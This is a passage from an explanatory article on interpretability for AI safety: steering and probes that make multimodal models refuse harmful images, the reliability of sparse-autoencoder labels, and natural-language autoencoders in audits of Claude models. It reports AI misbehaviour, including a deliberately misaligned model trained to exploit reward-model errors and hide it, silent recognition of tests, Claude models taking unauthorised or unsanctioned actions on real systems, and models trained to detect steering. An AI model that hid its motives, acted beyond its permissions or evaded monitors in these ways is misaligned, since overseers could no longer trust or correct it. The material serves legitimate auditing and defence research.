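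After the steering, a last probe checks whether the model is still following the attacker, and if so, ARGUS replaces the reply with a refusal. Without this check, 4.3% of the image attacks succeeded. The probe caught nearly all of the remaining failures, even though the steering could have skewed its result, since both rely on the same distinction.

The tests were narrow because every injected instruction told the model to print a list of random strings, and in the image tests the instruction appeared as black text in a white block beside the picture. The detection probe was nearly 100% accurate, but it may have needed to detect little more than the block. For an assistant that accepts photographs, a harder test would put the instruction where text normally appears, such as in the small print on a bottle.

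## Applying text-derived and named directions to images and video

AutoSteer trained its refusal matrix for LLaVA-OV partly on toxic images. To avoid needing harmful images, which are much harder to collect than harmful text, D'Incà and colleagues computed a refusal direction from written instructions and used it to steer five multimodal models. They published the method in June 2026 as Modality-Agnostic Refusal Steering (MARS).

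### Why safe images led to refusals

In their first experiments, D'Incà and colleagues amplified whatever refusal signal an activation already contained. If h is the activation at the last input token and d is the refusal direction scaled to length one, the steered activation is

h′ = h + α(h·d)d

This form of steering moves an activation that points towards refusal further that way, and one that points away from refusal further towards acceptance. It works only if activations for safe images point away from refusal, which they did not. In Gemma 3 4B, activations for safe and unsafe images pointed towards refusal about equally, which probably explains why the model refused 96.4% of safe images when steered at layer 10. The direction separated the two groups only slightly better in Qwen3-VL 8B and InternVL3.5 8B.

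The modality offset causes this overlap because it points towards refusal in these models. To estimate the offset, D'Incà and colleagues showed each model 128 randomly coloured images, which contain nothing dangerous, and averaged the activations. MARS subtracts this neutral mean, μ, before measuring the refusal signal.

For example, let the refusal direction be (1, 0) and the neutral mean (2, 0). An unsafe image has the activation (3, 1) and a safe one (1.8, 1). The original formula measures refusal signals of 3 and 1.8, so it pushes both images towards refusal. After subtraction the activations are (1, 1) and (−0.2, 1), and only the unsafe image still points towards refusal. MARS then applies a one-sided gate:

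s = max(0, (h − μ)·d)d

For the unsafe image, s is (1, 0), and MARS steers. For the safe image, s is zero, and MARS leaves the activation alone.

The correction reduced refusals of safe images from 99.2% to 7.3% on Molmo2 8B and from 14.8% to 2.2% on Qwen3-VL. On Qwen3-VL, refusals of unsafe images also fell, from 97.9% to 78.5%. Eight coloured images worked almost as well as 128. Subtracting a single average assumes that every image shifts the activations in the same way, but a screenshot full of text may shift them differently from a coloured rectangle.

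### How hard to push, and at which layer

Once the gate opens, MARS sets the length of the push from the activation's surroundings:

h′ = h + r(s/‖s‖)

Here r is the distance from the centred activation to the nearer of two averages, one for written instructions the model accepted and one for those it refused. The aim is to keep the activation in a region the text examples cover.

If the accepted average is (−1, 1) and the refused average is (2, 1), the unsafe image at (1, 1) is 1 away from the refused average, so a push of length 1 moves it to that average. A borderline image at (0.1, 1) is 1.1 away from the accepted average, so it gets a push of 1.1, which is larger than the push for the clearly unsafe image. The strength depends on the distance from known examples, not on how strongly the activation points towards refusal. A harmless photograph that lands just on the wrong side of the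 gate can therefore get a full push.

MARS chooses its layer using only text, by adding up three scores. The first is high if another set of instructions gives a similar refusal direction. The second measures how well the two averages classify new instructions as safe or unsafe, and the third measures how far harmless instructions lie on the safe side. MARS selected layer 26 of 34 for Gemma 3 4B. The choice of layer matters because steering at every layer made Gemma 3 and Molmo2 refuse fewer than 1% of unsafe images.

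### Results on images and video

In the image tests, the models had to write captions. In the video tests, they received an unsafe video with a harmless-sounding request. MMMU-Pro is a harder version of the MMMU knowledge test.

| Model | Safe images refused | Unsafe images refused | Unsafe videos refused | MMMU-Pro accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.1% → 1.3% | 18.2% → 43.3% | – | 26.5% → 26.6% |
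| Molmo2 8B | 0.1% → 7.3% | 0.2% → 68.1% | 28.8% → 69.2% | 34.8% → 34.8% |
| InternVL3.5 8B | 0.5% → 10.3% | 11.2% → 70.4% | 4.7% → 11.9% | 36.5% → 36.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.1% → 2.2% | 14.2% → 78.5% | 28.8% → 88.2% | 39.3% → 39.3% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.1% → 0.6% | 22.9% → 51.1% | 26.2% → 78.2% | 35.6% → 24.5% |

Qwen3-VL improved by 59.4 points on video, which is impressive for a method that uses no harmful images or videos. But D'Incà and colleagues give no refusal rate for harmless videos, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from recognising danger. InternVL3.5 improved only a little on video, although it improved a lot on images.

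Qwen3.5 lost 11.1 points on MMMU-Pro and 12.6 on MMMU, yet it refused almost none of the safe images. A low refusal rate on captions is evidently a poor guide to performance on other tasks. AdaSteer, an earlier text-based steering method, raised Qwen3.5's refusals on unsafe videos to 67.8% without lowering its accuracy on either test, so a company using the model might well prefer AdaSteer.

### Refusing for different reasons

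Counting refusals by stock phrases such as "I can't", as D'Incà and colleagues did, can produce both false positives and false negatives. If the photograph of the two bottles is blurred, the reply "I can't read the labels" would be counted as a refusal, but the warning "Never mix these, because they give off a toxic gas" would not.

Counting refusal phrases and judging safety gave different results on HADES, a set of harmful images combined with jailbreaks. With MARS, 88.3% of InternVL3.5's replies contained a refusal phrase, but a judge model rated only 79.8% safe. At least 8.5% of the replies therefore contained a refusal phrase but were rated unsafe. The judge saw only text, so some of those ratings may be wrong. In contrast, only 62.0% of Qwen3-VL's replies without steering contained a refusal phrase, but 92.0% were rated safe.

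In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) gave three models 900 questions that couldn't be answered from the accompanying images. A judge model classified each reply as an attempted answer or as a refusal for lack of visual evidence, on safety grounds or without a clear reason.

Many replies moved between these categories even when the total refusal rate barely changed. Suresh and colleagues told Qwen2.5-VL 7B to refuse unsafe requests, although none of the questions were unsafe. Its total refusal rate changed by only 1.6 percentage points, but 21.8% of its replies changed category.

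They also built a steering vector by taking the average activation for questions a model had refused and subtracting the average for questions it had answered. Both sets contained the same mix of question types. Across three models and seven versions of the prompt, steering raised refusals by 1.1 to 15.1 points. Between 43% and 82% of the new refusals cited missing evidence, and most of the others gave no clear reason. None of the models refused any of 704 requests to describe an image, but such requests are among the easiest to accept.

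On each model, the researchers compared their vector with two controls, a random vector of the same length and a vector built from shuffled labels, using two versions of the prompt. Their vector produced a refusal rate 4.9 to 11.9 points higher than the controls did, and every confidence interval excluded zero. Those intervals account for the choice of images but not the choice of control vectors. An arbitrary vector would beat both controls on one model about one time in three, and on all three models about one time in 27. This is decent evidence that the direction has a specific effect, but more control vectors would have made it much stronger with little extra work.

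Suresh and colleagues don't conclude that the models normally use this direction to decide whether an image contains enough evidence. The direction was also less effective than a plain instruction, which anyone can read. Asking the models to refuse when the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 19 to 45 points.

### When an image changes what a request means

The MARS image tests used pictures that were unsafe in themselves. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) studies requests whose wording is harmless until the image changes its meaning. One example asks for tips on swapping the components of "this mechanical item" alongside a photograph of a gun. In other examples the image is harmless too, and only the combination is risky. The paper calls the resulting loss of safety cross-modal safety drift.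 In a pilot test, a model replied safely to 98.3% of requests with harmful wording but to only 53.3% when the harm came from the image.

Xiao and colleagues read 200 unsafe replies by Qwen3-VL 8B. In 37% of them, the model didn't mention the dangerous detail, and in the other 63% it responded to the detail without raising concern. This fits the finding by Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues that models could usually identify hazards they had wrongly judged safe.

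One proposed explanation is that the model attends too little to dangerous parts of an image. In the layers that most affect refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention on text, while dangerous image tokens received 3.0% of the attention on the image. The gap could partly reflect how many tokens an image has, so the two shares aren't directly comparable. If attention were spread evenly, one harmful word in a ten-token request would get 10% of it, while three dangerous tokens in a 256-token image would get 1.2%.

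The proposed remedy, SRT, starts from another difference in means, the average activation for harmful text that the model refused minus the average for risky image-and-text requests that it answered. Adding such a vector at a late layer makes the model refuse almost anything, so SRT looks for a layer where the effect is more selective. Suppose a vector from one layer raises the refusal score by 6 for risky requests and 5 for harmless ones, while a vector from an earlier layer raises the scores by 4 and 1. SRT chooses the earlier layer because its gap is 3 rather than 1. Training then adjusts the vector to disturb harmless requests less while keeping its effect on risky ones.

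On the SIUO benchmark, where each image and each text is harmless alone, SRT lowered Qwen3-VL 8B's rate of unsafe replies from 46.7% to 19.8%. The share of replies that were both safe and helpful rose from 38.2% to 69.9%, so the model wasn't just refusing more. On HoliSafe, attacks that combined harmless text with an unsafe image still succeeded 64.5% of the time, down from 92.5%.

Two of the other scores are less informative because SRT's training used examples from the same benchmarks. Unsafe replies fell to 1.5% on VLSBench, which supplied 300 training examples. Training also used all 217 examples from MM-Vet, so the stable MM-Vet score can't show that SRT preserves the model's usefulness on new questions. Qwen3-VL 8B lost very little on two further tests of general ability, which is better evidence that it does.

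Correcting the modality offset alone didn't solve the problem. *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs* proposed a correction called ShiftDC. When Xiao and colleagues applied it to Qwen3-VL 8B, the attack success rate on HoliSafe's combinations of harmless text and harmless images rose from 56.7% to 86.5%. ShiftDC's developers might have tuned it better, but an offset correction has no obvious way to help the model detect when harmless text and a harmless image are dangerous together.

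Xiao and colleagues describe the SRT vector as "safety awareness", partly because adding it increases attention to dangerous image tokens. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but training rewarded the vector for its effects on the model, regardless of what it represents, and very different vectors can have the same effect. An operator can't check whether the name is accurate by looking at the vector.

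### Steering with thousands of named concepts

One response to this problem is to steer with concepts that already have names. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) did this with DACO, a system described in *Dictionary-Aligned Concept Control for Safeguarding Multimodal LLMs*. They took 15,661 concepts from WordNet, a database of English words, and searched a large collection of captioned images for examples of each.

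DACO looks for examples in which both the image and its caption match the concept. It in effect multiplies their two similarity scores. A pair with a caption score of 0.9 and an image score of 0.1 gets 0.09, so it ranks below a pair in which both score 0.5, which gets 0.25. Averaging would give both pairs 0.5. The concept's vector is the difference in means between the examples that match best and an equal number that match poorly. Another multimodal model then rates each concept as desirable or undesirable.

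Luo and colleagues next trained a sparse autoencoder, whose dictionary for Qwen2.5-VL 7B had 14,336 directions, of which 64 could be active at once. The named vectors served as a starting point, but training changes the directions, so the original names may no longer fit. DACO therefore classifies each direction again. It counts as undesirable if it lies close enough to the average of the most undesirable concepts, and as desirable if it lies close enough to the average of the most desirable ones. Most steering then follows one formula:

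h′ = h − Σ c_i u_i + γ Σ g_j

The u_i are the undesirable directions, c_i is the amount of u_i in the activation, and the g_j are the desirable directions. If "weapon" is (1, 0) and "kitchen" is (0, 1), an activation of (3, 2) contains three units of "weapon" and two of "kitchen". DACO removes the "weapon" part, which leaves (0, 2), and then adds the desirable directions.

That last sum is the same for every input, so part of DACO is an ordinary steering vector built from labelled directions. The steering doesn't use the directions' individual names, only whether each one belongs to the desirable group, the undesirable group or neither.

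The table compares DACO with other methods on Qwen2.5-VL 7B. A judge model gives each reply to a jailbreak a safety score of 1 if it is safe, 0.5 if it is controversial and 0 if it is unsafe.

| Method | Safety score | MMMU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.543 | 54.6% |
| Safety instruction in the prompt | 0.622 | 51.6% |
| Adding and subtracting concept vectors at set strengths | 0.675 | 44.1% |
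| Removing named concepts directly | 0.752 | 49.6% |
| DACO | 0.841 | 52.1% |

DACO had the best safety score and lost less accuracy than the other methods. It raised the refusal rate on harmless requests with alarming images from 9% to 11%, while the safety instruction raised it to 22%. DACO also made each token take about 15% longer to generate.

This result depended less on the names than one might expect. Removing named concepts directly keeps the link between each name and its vector, but it was less effective than DACO and slowed the model more. A sparse autoencoder that didn't start from the named vectors scored 0.822, close to DACO's 0.841, although it still needed the named concepts to sort its directions into groups.

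For one jailbreak attempt, the most active directions had labels such as "criminal record", "trial" and "aggressiveness", but also "approbation", "localization" and "capitalization". Luo and colleagues consider labels like these consistent with the intent of the request. The first three are plausible, but the others look arbitrary. Each label is the named concept nearest to the direction, which may still be a poor match. A useful control would be to shuffle the groups, so that random directions count as undesirable, and check whether the safety gain disappears.

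### Do the labels match what the features do?

The directions in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary are usually called features. If a feature's label is accurate, the feature should respond when the labeled concept appears in the input, and changing the feature should change that concept's role in the output. Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, measured both properties for 65,536 features of the image encoder CLIP.

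To score interpretability, they used a program that matches the images that activate a feature to the closest of 1,197 concepts. To score steerability, they gave the multimodal model LLaVA a blank white image, set one feature to a high value, and asked the model to say in one word what was in the image. They then checked how close the answer came to the feature's label, so a feature labelled "dog" scores well if the model answers "dog".

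Only 18.84% of the features scored above average on both interpretability and steerability. The cutoffs are averages, so this figure doesn't measure how many features fail in absolute terms, but it does show that the two measures are only weakly related. About 39% of features were above average for interpretability and 44% for steerability, so about 17% would be above average on both if the measures were independent. A feature with a fitting label is therefore only slightly more likely than others to steer the model towards that label.

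Many concepts also had no feature. The dictionary covered 96.3% of the 1,197 visual concepts but only 28.0% of 20,000 common English words, so a company that wants a feature for a specific concept, such as "bleach bottle", may not find one.

Kulkarni and colleagues address this by deleting the features with the lowest combined scores and training new ones for concepts that the user chooses, which is the "concept bottleneck" part of the system. They report average improvements of 32.1% in interpretability and 14.5% in steerability, though some of that gain may come simply from removing the lowest scorers. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where four of the researchers work, suggests that scientists could add concepts for the physical states in an experiment. The company could add concepts for household chemicals. That would help the model's developers name what is in a photograph, but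 the danger of mixing two products isn't visible in a photograph of them.

Individual labels can also be badly wrong even when the average score is good. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026, *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*) tested Anthropic's claims about sparse autoencoders on a text-only model, Llama 3.1 8B, and much of what they tried worked. A feature labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" responded to coffee in English, German and Japanese, and strengthening it changed the favourite drink the model named from a margarita to coffee.

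Other labels did not accurately describe what their features responded to. A feature labelled "references to coffee" also responded to "coffin", apparently because both words begin with the same token. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed it, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral. A feature labelled as detecting discussions of climate change was active on almost 97% of all tokens. Five features at one layer had labels about coffee, but words chosen to fit one label often activated a different feature more strongly.

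Suppressing a feature can remove safety advice from a model's answers. A feature labelled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences" also responded to exposure in photography. With this feature suppressed, the model no longer mentioned protective glasses when asked about chemical experiments and gave general advice about pouring chemicals. DACO could have a similar problem with the two bottles of cleaning fluid. If it removes "poison" from the activations as an undesirable concept, the model may lose the information it needs to warn the user.

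The effect of steering strength was also unpredictable. A small increase in a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer, and only a larger increase changed it to tennis. Ronge and colleagues chose these examples to show what can go wrong, so we can't infer from them how common such failures are. But the examples show that a company has to test each label it relies on, using inputs that share a word or an appearance with the concept but not its meaning.

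### Named features against simple probes

Simpler methods have mostly outperformed named features at detection. Google DeepMind cut back its research on sparse autoencoders partly because they did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, as Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported in March 2025.

Two other comparisons had similar results. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at tasks that had seemed to suit them, such as spotting misleading patterns in a dataset. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) found that simple baselines were better than sparse autoencoders at steering text models.

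A 2026 study, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. Real activations may behave differently, but the result weakens one argument for DACO, which is that its sparse autoencoders reproduce about 90% of the variation in activations. A sparse autoencoder can do that without capturing the concepts the model uses.

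Marks, an interpretability researcher, disagreed with Google DeepMind's interpretation of its test. He argued that even a perfect dictionary might not produce a classifier that generalizes better to unfamiliar data, so the test is weak evidence about the dictionary's quality. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the size of the gap was still a bad sign, because it meant that either the dictionary had missed the right concepts or "harmful intent" isn't a single concept inside the model.

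Another commenter in the same discussion pointed out that the model's version of "harmful intent" may differ slightly from the benchmark's. A probe learns the benchmark's version from its labels, which gives it an advantage there. The commenter suggested testing whether sparse autoencoders can predict the model's own behaviour, such as refusals.

Goodfire, which sells interpretability software, argues that most of these comparisons used clean labels and test data similar to the training data, so they may underestimate how well sparse autoencoders work in real use. DeepMind designed its test around unfamiliar data, so this criticism applies less to it.

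Marks would prefer a test in which people use their understanding of the features. In the hazard-symbol example, an engineer could remove the "hazard symbol" feature from a classifier and keep the features for dangerous substances, without collecting new photographs to separate the two. A plain linear probe has no such feature to remove. But this works only if the feature's label is right, and a feature called "hazard symbol" might also respond to every yellow triangle, or to the bottle.

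## How far these methods support an audit of a deployed system

An auditor of the photo assistant could be asked to check whether the probe and the steering step work as the company claims, to look for harmful behaviour that nobody has described yet, or to investigate after something has gone wrong. Probes and steering help most with checking the company's claims. For unknown behaviour and past incidents, newer methods that describe activations in words or compare individual neurons are more promising, but the evidence for them comes from text.

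### Checking a safeguard

Suppose the company claims that its probe catches 90% of harmful uploads. If that is true, an auditor who tests it on 400 new harmful images should see about 360 caught, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 6. A result of 340 would be more than three standard deviations too low, which is good evidence against the claim. The auditor needs the company's scores or alerts for this test, but not the activations.

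An auditor who sees only the assistant's replies cannot tell whether an unsafe reply occurred because the probe missed the request or because the steering was too weak. With the alert log, the auditor can tell these cases apart, and by switching off each part in turn, can measure how much it contributes. To support a causal claim, such as "the model refuses because it recognises the danger", the auditor also needs white-box access to run causal tests.

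A company could also lower the probe's threshold for the audit and raise it afterwards. To guard against this, the auditor can send some of the test images through ordinary user accounts and compare the refusal rates.

Auditors can learn little from a fixed set of test images about how a safeguard performs against attackers who adapt to it. Testing against such attackers takes time and inside knowledge. For example, a researcher from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the company's monitoring software (METR, 2026).

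### Turning activations into text

A probe can't be trained to detect a behaviour that nobody has labelled. Steering can help by suppressing something that hides the behaviour, as it did when Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, but someone still has to choose what to suppress. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't require anyone to choose in advance what to look for.

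A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives one activation in place of a word and writes a short description of it. The reconstructor reads only that description and tries to recover the activation. If h is the original activation and ĥ the reconstruction, training tries to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖²

Training had two stages because untrained copies produce nonsense when given an activation. In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and wrote what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbaliser learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce activations from the summaries. In the second stage, the verbaliser wrote its own descriptions and got a higher reward when the reconstructor's output was closer to the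 original activation, while the reconstructor kept learning from the new descriptions.

The first stage explained 30–40% of the variation in activations, and the second raised this to 60–80%. These percentages are based on squared distances, which makes the reconstructions seem closer to the original activations than they are. A reconstruction halfway between the average activation and the correct one scores 75%, because half the distance remains, which is a quarter of the squared distance.

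This training does not reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two models could have developed a private code. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

### What the method found in Claude Opus 4.6

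Anthropic used NLAs when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript that ended in Russian, the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the most obvious cue in the prompt, the word "vodka". Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" didn't stop the model from answering in Russian. The same early signal appeared in transcripts that ended in Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish.

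This made the researchers suspect faulty training data, and they found examples that paired a prompt translated into English with a reply still in the original language. The discovery is better evidence for the method than even many plausible descriptions, because the researchers could check the data without relying on the NLA.

In another case, the model had to use a calculator tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy, and a transcript alone can't show whether it meant to deceive. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool. They mentioned deception only at the reported answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but hadn't planned to mislead anyone. A separate method, which estimates how internal features influence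 an output, supported the claim about the early calculation, but the conclusion about intent remains an interpretation.

NLAs also produced evidence that the model sometimes recognised a test without saying so. For each transcript, the researchers took descriptions at 50 random points in the reply and counted the transcript as "aware" if any referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts were "aware" on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those 10, the model never mentioned being tested.

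The percentages are hard to interpret because a transcript counts as aware if any of its 50 descriptions mentions a test. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning one, about 5% of transcripts would count as aware by accident. In the comparison with real coding sessions, 2 of 50 counted as aware, and both were about designing evaluations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare conditions. The measure fell when they steered the model away from evaluation awareness, and it generally fell when they made test prompts more realistic, though several of those differences were within the noise.

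### A benchmark with a known answer

The researchers ran a harder test on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that Anthropic had deliberately misaligned. Anthropic first trained it on invented research documents describing 52 errors in reward models, which score replies during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of the errors and to hide that it was doing so.

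An auditing agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to find the reason for the odd behaviour. Agents with an NLA could do this without access to the training data, which earlier tools had not reliably allowed. Typically, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions of it as a known reward-model bias. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. NLAs also raised the success rate of agents that could search all the training data. But when agents could search only the part that contained the invented documents, a plain text search worked very well and the NLA was almost a distraction.

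The benchmark favoured the method in two ways. The hidden motive already had a name and a written explanation, whereas a real one may have neither. The researchers also placed the NLA at a layer where earlier work had found a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA placed two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned individual biases but never the underlying motive. An auditor who didn't know the answer would have no particular reason to choose the right layer.

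NLAs also didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours that agents found. They mainly helped agents find the causes of behaviours they had already seen, so an audit still needs a wide range of behavioural tests.

### Comparing neurons before and after fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes an open model can also compare the weights from before and after. Shone and Dunlap (2026) argue in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that individual neurons are easier to understand when researchers look at what they add to the output. For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the New Testament. The tool is called John the Ripper, the New Testament text is about the author of the fourth Gospel, and the neuron adds "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated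 concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

In the second part of that work, Shone and Dunlap compare each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. If fine-tuning has added a hidden behaviour, some of the neurons that changed most may reveal it. They tested this on models with backdoors, models that misbehaved broadly after narrow training, and models that had picked up traits from another model's seemingly unrelated output. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours.

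They also examined models that developers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge behind something like a backdoor instead of removing it. A behavioural test would show only that the model now gives wrong answers. An internal method can help check whether the knowledge is still there, which matters because hidden knowledge might come back with the right prompt or a little more training.

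The tests of NLAs used text, and Shone and Dunlap chose their neurons partly by the passages that activate them. There is no comparable evidence for images or audio. Compute would also be a problem with images. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so describing one layer's activations for the 256 image tokens of a single photograph in Gemma 3 4B would take about 128,000 tokens. Even with text, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Training an NLA also takes substantial compute, with the second stage for Gemma 3 27B running for a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs.

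An auditor could start by comparing the descriptions at a few positions in pairs of photographs that differ in one detail, such as whether a bottle contains bleach or water. If none of the descriptions changed, they would be of little use for explaining how the assistant handles household chemicals.

### Reconstructing an incident

After an incident, the first problem is finding all the relevant records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the original search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth case. The search had left out a set of transcripts from tests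 that also turned out to have internet access.

Anthropic noticed the gap while collecting transcripts for METR, so preparing for an outside review was useful before the review began. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A simple filter for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, passed 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) to Claude. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious. A probe could have served as another filter, but it would not have flagged transcripts that nobody thought to include in the search.

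A transcript shows which commands a model ran, but may not show whether the model believed its targets were real. Better network isolation might be enough to prevent a repeat if the model was mistaken, but not if it knew they were real and carried on. The same question can arise when internet access is intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Lindsey says his interpretability team contributed to both investigations.

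Investigators rarely need to have stored the activations in advance, because they can recompute them by running the recorded tokens through the model again. This requires keeping the exact inputs, the reply and the model version. For the photo assistant, the inputs include the original image and the software that resized it. Keeping these records takes much less storage than keeping the activations. At two bytes per number, one layer of Gemma 3 4B produces about 51 megabytes of activations for a conversation of 10,000 tokens, and all 34 layers produce 1.7 gigabytes.

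Asking the model to write a new reply is less reliable. In one experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but it gave an even one because its instructions mentioned a reward for even numbers. The result changed with small details of the prompt and apparently couldn't be reproduced through the public version of the model, so an investigator with only public access might have concluded that the incident never happened.

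Investigators can also edit the model's activations on the recorded input. In the same experiment, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's descriptions, turned the difference into a steering vector and added it at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than with a random vector. A test like this can show whether an internal state could have affected the model's action in an incident.

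### Descriptions that sound right

NLA descriptions contain many false statements, and the rate stayed roughly flat during training. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text didn't mention. Statements about general themes were more often true than statements about details, and statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more often true than isolated ones.

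An auditor can use these patterns to decide which statements to follow up. But the researchers measured them on statements about the input, which anyone can check against the text. They can't check a statement such as "the model suspects a test" that way. The verbaliser is a capable language model, so it might infer from an activation about blackmail that the scene looks like a test, even if the original model did not. A finding therefore needs support from something other than the NLA, as with the faulty training data.

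### Probes after a model update

A probe can fail after an update even if the model behaves exactly as before. The earlier probe, with weights (2, −1) and bias −1, gave the activation (1.5, 0.5) a raw score of 1.5. Suppose the new version stores the same two numbers in the opposite order, with its later layers adjusted to match. The activation becomes (0.5, 1.5) and the probe's score falls to −1.5, so the alarm no longer goes off. Swapping the probe's weights as well restores the original score.

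*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two models give identical output scores, then under standard conditions their final-layer activations differ only by an invertible matrix and a constant shift. A linear probe on one model therefore has an exact counterpart on the other, usually with different weights. Real updates also change behaviour, and most safety probes read earlier layers, so the theorem doesn't predict how much performance a given probe will lose after an update. Tsatsos found that moving probes from base models to chat models built from them caused only small losses.

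Lee and Kondor also transferred safety monitors from Qwen-7B to Mistral-7B without any labels for Mistral. They aligned only the part of the activations that a set of probes could read, which showed where the transferred monitors lacked coverage. The company has an easier option. Its labels belong to the images and requests, so it can run the same examples through the new model and retrain the probe. The old error rates don't carry over, so it also has to repeat the tests and choose a new threshold.

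### Models that notice steering

Steering is useful in an audit partly because a model presumably doesn't detect changes to its activations. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven text models to report when someone had added a steering vector and which concept it represented. The best model detected 95.5% of the vectors for concepts it hadn't seen in training and named 71.2% of the concepts correctly. Before this training, no model had detected more than 8.1%. None of the trained models reported steering when there was none.

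A push to a model's activations is easier to detect when it is large compared with the usual variation in that direction. If activations normally vary with a standard deviation of 2, a push of 1 is hard to distinguish from normal variation, while a push of 8 is four standard deviations and easy to see. In Gemma 2 9B, the detection rate was close to zero below a strength of 1 and above 90% at a strength of 2.

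Detecting the vector didn't help the models resist it. After training, all five models tested on factual questions were easier to steer towards wrong answers, by 4 to 25 percentage points. This is partly because strong steering had often made the original models incoherent, whereas the trained models stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer.

A model might treat steering as a sign that it is being tested, and behave better. The experiment doesn't show this, since the models only reported what they noticed, and only after special training. Auditors concerned about this can try vectors made in different ways, because detection fell to 9% or less for directions that pointed well away from those used in training, and quite different vectors can have similar effects on behaviour.

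### When nothing is found

If a harmful behaviour occurs in 0.1% of conversations, a sample of 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one case. An auditor who finds nothing in such a sample with a perfect detector can therefore be fairly confident that the rate is below about 0.1%. If the detector catches only half of the cases, the auditor can only conclude that the rate is below about 0.2%. If it cannot detect the behaviour, finding nothing puts no limit on the rate. The auditor therefore needs examples known to contain the behaviour to measure how many the detector catches, which is a good reason to build deliberately misaligned models.

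Success on the known examples may not carry over. In the benchmark, the output of an NLA at the wrong layer omitted the model's hidden motive. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also point out that a model with a backdoor may be unable to put its trigger into words, and that an NLA might miss the trigger for the same reason.

In his 2025 essay *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda doubts that interpretability will show with high reliability that a very capable model isn't deceptive. Current tools capture only part of what happens inside a model, their errors are hard to measure, and failing to find deception doesn't prove its absence. He doesn't think testing a model's behaviour would be reliable enough either, because a capable deceptive model could behave well in tests. He still wants interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

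Another layer adds more when it catches cases that the others miss. If transcript review and a probe each miss 20% of harmful conversations, together they miss 4% when their misses are independent and 20% when they miss the same conversations. An auditor can measure this overlap on known cases, and it is more useful to know than either method's miss rate.

### What outsiders get to see

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how much a safety argument can depend on not finding problems. It claims that severe misalignment that is both unknown and pervasive is "very unlikely", based partly on experience with earlier models and the results of an alignment assessment. One limitation it lists is that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

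Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this section for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models' capabilities were still limited. They thought the evidence was far too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these made its monitoring seem weaker than the published evidence suggested.

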